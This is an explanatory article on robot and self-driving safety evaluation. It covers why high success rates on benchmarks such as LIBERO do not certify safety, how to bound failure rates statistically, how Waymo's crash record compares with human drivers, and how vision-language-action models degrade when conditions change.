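# Does good in-distribution performance certify that a robot is safe when its constraints conflict?

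## What would it mean to certify a robot from its test results?

Embodied artificial intelligence (AI) systems sense the physical world and act in it through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. Developers mostly judge these systems by how often they complete a task under conditions like those they were trained in. Whether a high completion rate also shows that a robot is safe is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the robot cannot meet all its safety requirements at once.

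*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) arranges embodied systems by capability. A face-recognition lock only perceives. A museum guide robot also interprets a scene and holds a conversation, a self-driving car plans its own path, and robot arms and humanoids handle objects. Errors in earlier steps carry into later ones. If the vision component mistakes a person for a coat stand, every later step proceeds as if no one were there.

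### Policies, episodes and success rates

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors deliver an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. The control software selects an action, and the motors carry it out. The next observation reflects the result of that action. Roboticists call the function that maps observations (and any instruction) to the next action a policy. It is usually learned from data.

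A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot movements. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design, in which a large pretrained model interprets the images and instruction, and a second network, the action expert, turns that interpretation into movements. Developers train the action expert on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Many recent VLA models transform random numbers into a short sequence of movements, which the robot carries out before the model receives new images and generates the next sequence. Since each sequence changes what the camera sees next, a small difference early in an attempt can become a large one by the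 end.

Developers test a policy by running it, and they usually report a success rate, the share of episodes that succeed. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the common scoring rule as a yes-or-no check of whether the robot satisfied the goal condition before time ran out. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, ran LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, with 40 tasks and 50 starting arrangements per task, or 2,000 episodes in all. Tests on physical robots use fewer episodes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), for example, cites a protocol with 200 episodes per task in simulation and 50 on hardware. Physical scenes have to be restored by hand; in the procedure of *Memory Without Curation* (2026), the operator resets and reshuffles the scene before every attempt.

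The resulting number is an average over a distribution, meaning a range of situations together with how often each occurs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as its mean score over environments sampled from one stated distribution. If a dangerous situation makes up one episode in a thousand, a robot that mishandles it every time can still score 99.9%.

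A situation is in-distribution when it comes from the same range and mix as the training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training or testing and those the robot encounters in use. It can be just a change in how often familiar situations occur. For example, a delivery robot may have encountered people walking up behind it in a handful of training episodes and then go to work in a hospital where this happens all day.

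The operating domain, by contrast, is something people declare. It is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, tasks) for which they say the system is fit, and technical standards call it the operational design domain. Nothing guarantees that it matches the situations in the training data. For robots that accept open-ended instructions, it may even be unclear how to compare the two. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that such robots often contain components trained on internet-scale data, and ask what it could mean for a situation to lie outside the distribution of the internet.

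### Completing a task and completing it safely

A score of "97% success" is direct evidence only that the robot usually completes the task in situations like those in the test. A reader may also take it to mean that the robot rarely causes harm, or that both claims will hold throughout some stated domain.

A robot's success rate measures how often it completes its tasks, and can miss unsafe behaviour along the way. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 66 simulated tasks with hazards placed in the scene. In one episode, a robot arm lifted a pot as required, so the episode counts as a success. But the arm spent about 40% of the episode inside the warning margin around a heated area, and at one point it crossed the hard limit on its clearance from its surroundings. If it had stopped halfway and left the pot where it was, without burning, striking or spilling anything,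 the episode would have counted as a failure.

Lyu and colleagues sort episodes by both success and safety, which gives four outcomes. For OpenVLA-oft, the best of the four policies they evaluated in full, 42% of episodes were safe successes, 6% unsafe successes, 37% safe failures and 15% unsafe failures. A conventional report would give only the overall success rate of 48%.

Policies with high success rates still break safety rules. Fan and colleagues took existing benchmarks, kept the tasks and scoring unchanged, and checked the recorded motion against a set of safety rules. An episode broke a rule if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an object the robot should not have touched moved more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees where the task did not require tilting. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their LIBERO tasks, yet each broke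 at least one applicable rule in 18–28% of episodes. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the *successful* episodes broke at least one. The policy with the highest success rate there, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine on safety.

How alarming these percentages are depends on where the limits are set. Nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as a violation, though few people would call it harm. When Fan and colleagues relaxed all their limits together, to values including 500 newtons, 50 millimetres and 30 degrees, unsafe successes fell from 17.9% of episodes to 2.1% on LIBERO, and from 25.1% to 10.3% in the kitchen tasks. They also warn that the simulator models brief impacts inaccurately, and that "safety" in their tables means compliance with the applicable rules, not certified physical safety. A small trial on a real arm still found 4 unsafe successes among 26. The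 size of the gap between success and safety is therefore open to argument, but there is much less doubt that it exists, particularly as other groups find it with other rules. In *SafeStage* (2026), which assigns a safety requirement to each scenario, 70.84% of successful episodes broke the requirement. Adding a general safety reminder to the instruction lowered this only to 69.98%.

Failed episodes need to be interpreted with the same care. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a low safety cost can mean that the robot took a safer path to the goal or that the episode ended before it got there. A robot that never moved would pass most safety checks. Yet in Fan and colleagues' data, 58% of failed episodes broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. A robot that fails at its task may simply have halted, like the arm beside the pot, but we can't assume that it did.

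Showing that performance persists across a domain is a further step. Statistical methods can put a lower bound on a success rate, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such bounds do not establish robustness to distribution shift. The same is true of a measured safety rate.

### When constraints conflict

A constraint is a condition on the robot's behaviour. A hard constraint must hold, while a soft one should hold where possible, and the robot may partly give it up for a penalty. Lyu and colleagues' monitor applies both kinds to a single quantity. For a hot surface, they compute a margin *q*, the distance to the heated region minus the minimum safe radius. If *q* falls below zero, the monitor records a violation. If *q* lies between zero and a small positive value *ε*, the robot is still within the limit but accumulates a penalty that grows as the margin shrinks. In other cases the soft constraint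 concerns something else, such as arriving on time.

A constraint conflict is a situation in which no available action satisfies every constraint. Sometimes the instruction creates the conflict, and Lyu and colleagues' list of hazards includes commands whose safety conditions contradict each other. The task may sometimes create one too. Fan and colleagues found that in one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a safety rule. It may be impossible to do the task within the rules as written, or the policies may all share the same fault. Fan and colleagues rightly leave this open, since a single success without a violation would show that the task doesn't force one.

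Conflicts can also arise from movement alone. Suppose a mobile robot is in a corridor too narrow for it to move aside, with a shelf ahead and a person approaching from behind. The robot must keep its distance from both. At first it can stay clear of the person by rolling forward, but as it nears the shelf it has to slow down, and the person gains on it. If the person keeps walking, eventually going forward brings the robot too close to the shelf, while braking leaves it too close to the person and reversing brings it closer still.

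Each requirement is reasonable, and the robot could meet either one alone. Its sensors may be working perfectly. Its last action before the conflict may have been the best one available, and the mistake may have been to enter the corridor at that speed, or at all. Once the requirements conflict, the outcome depends on which one the robot violates. Most people would sacrifice the distance to the shelf, but somebody has to have made that ranking, and the policy has to act on it. A thousand successful trips down an empty corridor provide no evidence on either point, but a thousand trips with people around might, if some of those people walked close behind the robot near the shelf and the testers recorded more than whether it arrived.

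### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People often describe a robot's behaviour in such a moment as unpredictable, and the word has at least three meanings here.

A robot can be certified from its test results because the tests did not reveal its unsafe behaviour. The tests may leave out some situations, or the way they handle an event may hide the problem. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examines simulated agents that follow route instructions through buildings. Many tests of such agents let an agent that hits an obstacle slide along it and carry on, and the usual score does not count the collision. Under this rule, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful episodes of six published agents included contact with an obstacle. When obstacles blocked the agents instead, success rates dropped by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

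It can also mean that an onlooker cannot foresee what the robot will do. Sinha and colleagues distinguish legible motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal early, from motion that is predictable in their narrower sense, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The person in the corridor needs both, because she has to work out whether the robot's goal is to stop at the shelf and then judge how it will slow down. An engineer with a complete test record might know what the robot will do even when she can't tell.

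Finally, a robot may behave differently when the same situation is repeated, because many VLA models start from random numbers. When Yao and colleagues ran one such model repeatedly in the same task scenario, changing only the random numbers, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Lee and colleagues describe a robot stacking cubes, where some random draws can make the motion drift so that a cube falls. They trace much of the drift to the average of the random numbers used for each movement sequence. The numbers average zero in the long run, but the few used in one sequence rarely do, and their nonzero average pushes the whole sequence in one direction. In three models, the direction of this average closely matched the direction of the drift, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect alignment. Retraining one model to resist the effect, and removing the average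 before each sequence, raised its average success on a real robot from 40% to 68%.

*Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) tested a policy of this random kind on a simulated tool-hanging task, running it eight times from each of 100 starting states. About a quarter of the attempts failed, yet every starting state led to at least one success. A test with one attempt per starting state, as in the 2,000 LIBERO episodes above, cannot distinguish a starting state that the robot always handles from one that it handles three times in four. Removing the randomness does not by itself prevent failures. A different policy, run on the same task without noise, succeeded only 81% of the time.

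One of these meanings can apply without the others, and each calls for a different remedy. A policy with no randomness can reliably do something terrible in a situation that nobody tested. Engineers may also know a random policy's failure rate to within a percentage point without knowing whether the next attempt will fail. More varied tests address the untested situation, and repeated runs from the same start show the effect of chance. Neither helps the person in the corridor, who needs to be able to tell from the robot's motion what it is about to do.

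### What a certificate has to contain

Certifying a robot means vouching that it meets a requirement, so that other people can rely on it without checking it themselves. The certifier needs a claim, a domain in which the claim holds, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim across the whole domain. Safety engineers call the written form of this a safety case.

For the corridor robot, the claim might be that it never moves to within a given distance of a person. The domain would specify the width of the corridors, the robot's speed and load, and how fast and how closely people may walk behind it. Evidence could come from test episodes, mathematical proof or experience in service. The argument is the difficult part, because any useful domain contains more situations than anyone can test, and the argument has to show that the evidence also applies to the untested ones.

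Sinha and colleagues expect the case that a general-purpose robot is safe to rest heavily on evaluation. They add that real-world safety tests are themselves unsafe, slow and expensive, and that much of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulators, question-and-answer benchmarks and small hardware trials. They see the central challenge as making these tests trustworthy enough to support a safety claim.

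A success rate alone is evidence about whether the robot completes tasks. To support the claim about the corridor, testers would also have to record the robot's distances to people in situations that represent the declared domain. The argument would then have to explain what the robot does when it cannot keep both distances, including which one it reduces, by how much, and why anyone should expect the policy to behave that way.

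## How much can a clean test record show if conditions stay the same?

A test record with no failures does not show that a robot's failure rate is zero. This is true even if the situations it meets in use come from exactly the same distribution as those in the test, the testers notice every failure, no episode affects the next, and nobody changes the policy afterwards. Under these conditions, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out.

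### What a record without failures rules out

Let *p* be the probability that the robot fails in any one episode. A failure can be whatever the testers decide to count, from dropping a cup to hitting a person. The robot gets through one episode without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent episodes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

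(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest failure rate left open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of that length would have no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this robot's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability would also depend on what people knew about the robot before the test.

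At five minutes per episode, including resets, 30,000 episodes would fill more than 300 eight-hour days. To have a good chance of passing, the robot would also need a failure rate considerably lower than 1 in 10,000. A robot that failed once in 20,000 episodes, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. The testers could design the test to allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,000 episodes to support the same claim.

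How low the failure rate needs to be depends partly on how often the robot works. A household robot that does 20 tasks a day with 99.9% success fails about 7 times a year. That may be tolerable if it drops a sock each time, but not if it drops a kettle. A thousand such robots would fail about 20 times a day.

A clean overall record is even weaker evidence about any rare kind of situation within it. Suppose the corridor robot's constraints conflict in one trip out of 1,000, and it completes 30,000 trips without touching anyone. Its overall rate of contact is then below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. But only about 30 of those trips involved a conflict, and for 30 clean trips the formula gives an upper bound of 9.5%. The robot could be hitting people in nearly one conflict out of ten and still have produced this record by luck.

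### How many episodes robot researchers run

Most published robot evaluations are far too short to give tight bounds of this kind. A team at the Toyota Research Institute developed the protocol of 50 hardware episodes per task. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the team chose that number arbitrarily, without deriving it from a target precision. The protocol is otherwise careful, since the testers do not know which policy they are running and they randomise the order of the policies. Other projects report less. RoboArena, in which seven institutions compare policies over thousands of episodes, gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of episodes per policy. The Colosseum, a simulated benchmark, evaluates hundreds of test sets with one training run and one evaluation run per baseline.

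A confidence interval is the range of true success rates consistent with the data. For a policy that succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes, or 76%, *Physical AI* puts the lower end of that range at about 64%. Many claimed improvements between robot policies are about 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% success four times out of five takes about 356 independent episodes per policy.

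These figures assume that episodes are independent, which is often untrue in physical testing because episodes may share an operator, a camera position or a worn gripper. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial jobs, has the robot perform the jobs one after another without a reset. Each job starts from whatever state the previous jobs left behind, so counting ten jobs in one run as ten independent results understates the uncertainty. Similarly, if the claim is that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts.

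Recent statistical methods aim to reach conclusions from fewer episodes. In an ordinary test, the experimenter fixes the number of episodes beforehand. Checking the results after every episode and stopping once they seem convincing produces too many false findings, because each check is another opportunity for the results to cross the threshold by chance. A sequential test allows for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check, which keeps the total chance of a false finding within the chosen limit. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test called STEP for deciding which of two policies succeeds more often. STEP needed up to 32% fewer episodes than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended sequential testing to measures other than success and failure. Scores for partial progress can greatly reduce the number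 of episodes needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which a difference that took 80 episodes to establish from successes and failures took only 18 from a continuous score.

Developers should use these methods to find out which of two policies is better, but the methods don't reduce the number of failure-free episodes needed to show that failures are rare. From successes alone, any valid test needs at least about 30,000 episodes to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, because a robot with that failure rate would have more than a 5% chance of completing a shorter run without a failure. A continuous score, such as the closest distance to a person, can reveal near misses, but inferring the collision rate from them requires an assumption about how near misses lead to collisions.

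### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced a more severe form of this difficulty decades ago. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

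In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait on average more than 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

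Finding and fixing faults, then extrapolating the improvement, does not make the testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. Removing six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after the 23rd bug was removed, but finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in failure data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the accumulated test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

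Engineers can overload a beam to find its breaking point, but they can't learn much by pushing software harder in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and that success on one input does not guarantee success on a similar one. The same concern applies to learned policies.

How much testing can show depends on the system, the confidence required and the number of trials people can run, so these arguments do not set a universal limit. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that even sympathetic readers credited them with a fixed numerical limit they had never proposed. Cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests possible, though the results then depended on whether the simulator and the program that judges the results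 were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a conclusion that some people drew from their work, that regulators may certify a system on good engineering practice alone because nobody can demonstrate the required reliability. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they argued, society can decline to deploy the system or openly accept a less stringent requirement.

A less stringent requirement would be reasonable for many robots. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A warehouse robot that moves slowly and weighs little does not need the reliability of a flight control system. But even showing that a robot causes at most one serious injury per million tasks would take about 3 million clean episodes, and no robot laboratory runs hardware tests on that scale.

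### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the tested system stays the same. A developer might release a new version after its robot has completed 30,000 episodes without harm. Littlewood and Strigini considered the more favourable case of a repair to a known fault. Most software reliability models assumed that repairs work, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that a repair had not introduced one except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

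Old test evidence is harder to apply to an updated robot when its policy is learned. A programmer who changes one function can sometimes show that the rest of the program does not depend on it. Retraining may adjust millions of parameters together, which can change the robot's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. Unless the developer can give a reason to expect the same behaviour as before, the count of clean episodes, strictly speaking, restarts at zero. A team that improves its policy every month may therefore never accumulate 30,000 episodes on any one version.

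### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

Self-driving cars offer the best chance to overcome these limits, because a fleet on public roads collects far more experience than a laboratory. Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, treated each mile as a trial in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

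That distance is the minimum, for a fleet with a perfect record. If the cars have some fatal crashes, showing that their fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance, so showing a 5% lower rate would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

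They left open what could be shown after release. In testimony to Congress titled *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) suggested letting a limited number of vehicles onto the roads first and raising the limit once their record showed they were safe.

### Waymo's crash record

The taxi company Waymo now has a record on that scale. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

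| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. Police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, which probably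 favours the human drivers.

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals and finds all three overall reductions statistically significant. The published figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. For a count of 3, the exact method that Waymo uses for crash rates gives an interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85% to 99% if we ignore uncertainty in the benchmark. The estimates have also been steady. Waymo reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% in serious-injury, airbag and injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94%, 82% and 82% at 220 million.

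Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, although it published the methods in peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the data. Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo worked on that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent either.

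This is strong evidence that a driverless fleet can injure fewer people than the human drivers around it do on average. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers. The domain is also limited. Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the cities in the comparison get little snow.

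The size of the benefit varies with the kind of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 rather than 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 rather than 169). Dividing the crashes into finer categories would soon leave too few in each to compare. The comparison has no category for situations in which the car could not satisfy all its constraints, and human crash records don't count them either.

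Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to compare separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 3 deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of ruling out that rate at 95% confidence. The comparison is rough because the national figure covers all roads and vehicles.

The mileage also spans many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and notes that most of the miles come from recent versions. Because the pooled rate covers several years of service, a fault in the latest release might not show up in it for some time. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough beforehand, using a separate set of tests and a safety case rather than the crash comparison. It uses the crash record later to check whether that process worked.

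## What happens to high-scoring robot models when conditions change?

Robot models that complete more than 90% of their tasks in a standard simulator can fail almost every time once the camera moves or the arm starts in a different pose. The test records in the previous section supported claims about failure rates only while conditions stayed the same. Since 2025, several groups have measured how models perform when conditions change, mostly with altered versions of LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks mentioned earlier.

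### How LIBERO works

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created the 130 tasks in *LIBERO* to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. They took common phrasings, such as "Open ...", from descriptions of everyday human activities and filled in objects available in the simulator. For each instruction, they chose a scene and the objects' possible starting positions. They wrote the goal as a list of conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open", and an episode succeeds once all of them hold. People steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task.

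The usual test today uses 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. Every task in the spatial suite is to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location. The object suite varies the item to pick up. The goal suite keeps the same objects and layout but varies what the robot should do with them. The long suite combines steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door.

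VLA developers train a policy on demonstrations of these tasks, then test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that training and testing use the same instruction, scenery, objects and goal. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. *APT* (2026), whose model scores 96.1% on LIBERO, accordingly treats the benchmark as mainly a measure of in-distribution task completion.

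LIBERO is the most common benchmark in the field. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. To find out what a high score requires, they trained a simple policy with about 90 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 7 billion in the widely used model OpenVLA. It had no component for reading language and received only an identifier for each task. It scored between 92% and 100% on LIBERO's four task suites, and on three of them it came within one percentage point of the best published result. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a high LIBERO score doesn't show whether a model has broader abilities. They don't claim that other high-scoring models lack them.

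The high-scoring policies do still work well within a narrow range of conditions. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions with LIBERO's own generator, the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point, so the policies had not simply memorised the test episodes.

That range can be narrower than the training range. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, a robot attempts five instructions in a row. During training, the blocks on the table may start anywhere within a range of poses, but the standard test always starts them in the same poses. When Jiang and colleagues drew the test poses from the full training range, the average number of instructions completed by the policy X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14. A good benchmark score may therefore not show that a policy performs well even across the conditions it trained on.

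### Changing one thing at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the LIBERO test in seven ways: they moved the camera, changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instructions, altered the lighting, replaced the background textures, blurred or distorted the images, and rearranged or added objects. They ran ten models on the changed test without retraining them. The table gives the success rates of four of these models, in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster, retuned version of OpenVLA, and π0 is a VLA model that generates movements from random numbers in the way described earlier.

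| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

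Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some of them. But the camera could move to twice its original distance from the scene or swing around it by tens of degrees, and a model trained with one fixed camera had little chance to learn to cope with that. Failures after a change in starting pose are harder to excuse, because a robot arm in service will often begin a task from wherever the last one left it. The joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6 to 29 degrees.

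Models still performed well when instructions were reworded, and Fei and colleagues suspected that this was because the instructions had little effect on the models' behavior. When the researchers replaced the instruction with an empty one, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object suite, and its performance dropped substantially only on the long suite. They then changed the target, replacing an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup with one to pick up the tomato sauce from the same scene. Success fell almost to zero because the arm usually went on fetching the original object.

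The models seem to have relied more on the object's position than on its identity. Adding distracting objects to the scene made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object caused large drops in performance.

Fei and colleagues also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs. If one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 70%, both together should leave 56%, provided that neither makes the other worse. Measured success under two changes was consistently below the figure calculated this way. Tests that alter one condition at a time therefore overestimate performance in a workplace where several conditions differ at once.

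### Grasping at absent objects

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 on a separate set of tasks, altering the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Success rates above 90% on standard LIBERO fell to almost zero when objects moved or the task changed slightly, even when the new task consisted of parts that had appeared in training. The other changes did less damage, and their effect varied between models. π0.5 was somewhat more robust than the others, succeeding in 38% of goal-suite episodes after the objects moved, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

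Individual episodes show more clearly what went wrong. In one task the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the bottle for a can of alphabet soup, the model grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. The arm made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless letters. In another scene the robot could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

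These failures look like playback of a memorised movement. Someone who watched only the standard test would have no reason to suspect this, because the bottle was always there.

### Faults at different strengths

Conditions can also change inside the robot, for example when a sensor degrades or a command arrives late. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances to the images, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, its commands and the physical scene. It applied each disturbance separately, at three strengths, to 40 tasks with five starting conditions per task. With 200 undisturbed episodes per model, this gave 13,400 episodes per model and 93,800 in total.

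| Model | Undisturbed success (%) | Disturbed success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both had a 95% success rate without disturbances, but their rates differed by 7.7 percentage points with them. The undisturbed scores did not predict this difference. The tie may be partly luck, because 190 successes in 200 episodes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

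The models' results varied more between disturbances than the averages show. Covering 10% to 40% of the image did the most damage overall, leaving the models with about a third of their undisturbed success rate on average. Delays in carrying out commands hurt every model, and at the longest delay, five time steps, the models kept between 16% and 45% of their undisturbed success rate. The effect of motion blur depended on both the model and the strength of the blur. π0.5 kept 67% of its undisturbed success rate under mild blur, 36% under medium blur and almost none under strong blur. TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three strengths, so a test using only mild blur would have missed the difference between the two models.

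One result doesn't fit easily with the claim that models ignore language. Chen and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to instructions without changing the original request. Even one added clause made OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fail almost every time. The other five models kept 60% or more of their undisturbed success rates. Yet OpenVLA-OFT did well with an empty instruction in Fei and colleagues' object suite. If it ignored instructions altogether, an extra clause could not have hurt it. Perhaps it needs no instruction when the scene makes the task obvious but fails when the text looks unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues suggest examining how the instruction is formatted and what range of instructions the model trained on.

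### Do better training and newer models solve the problem?

Training on more varied conditions can prevent much of the performance loss. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional episodes with varied conditions, and its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

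The improvement was uneven because the extra training data varied the camera, lighting, background, wording and image noise, and added distracting objects, but did not vary the starting pose. The training cameras also differed from the test cameras by as little as 5 degrees. Retraining brought more of the test conditions into the training distribution, but did little for the starting pose. This approach is useful if developers know which conditions will vary.

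Models from 2026 do better without such extra data. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the model ABot-M0 only on standard LIBERO. It scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% across the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, with one attempt at each variant. With a changed starting pose it still succeeded 60.8% of the time, roughly ten times as often as π0 in the earlier tests. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports similar scores, 97.2% and 79.5%. *StellaVLA* (2026) reaches 85.1% by giving the model a demonstration of the task as input while it runs. This helped least when objects had moved, because the demonstration then showed them in the wrong places.

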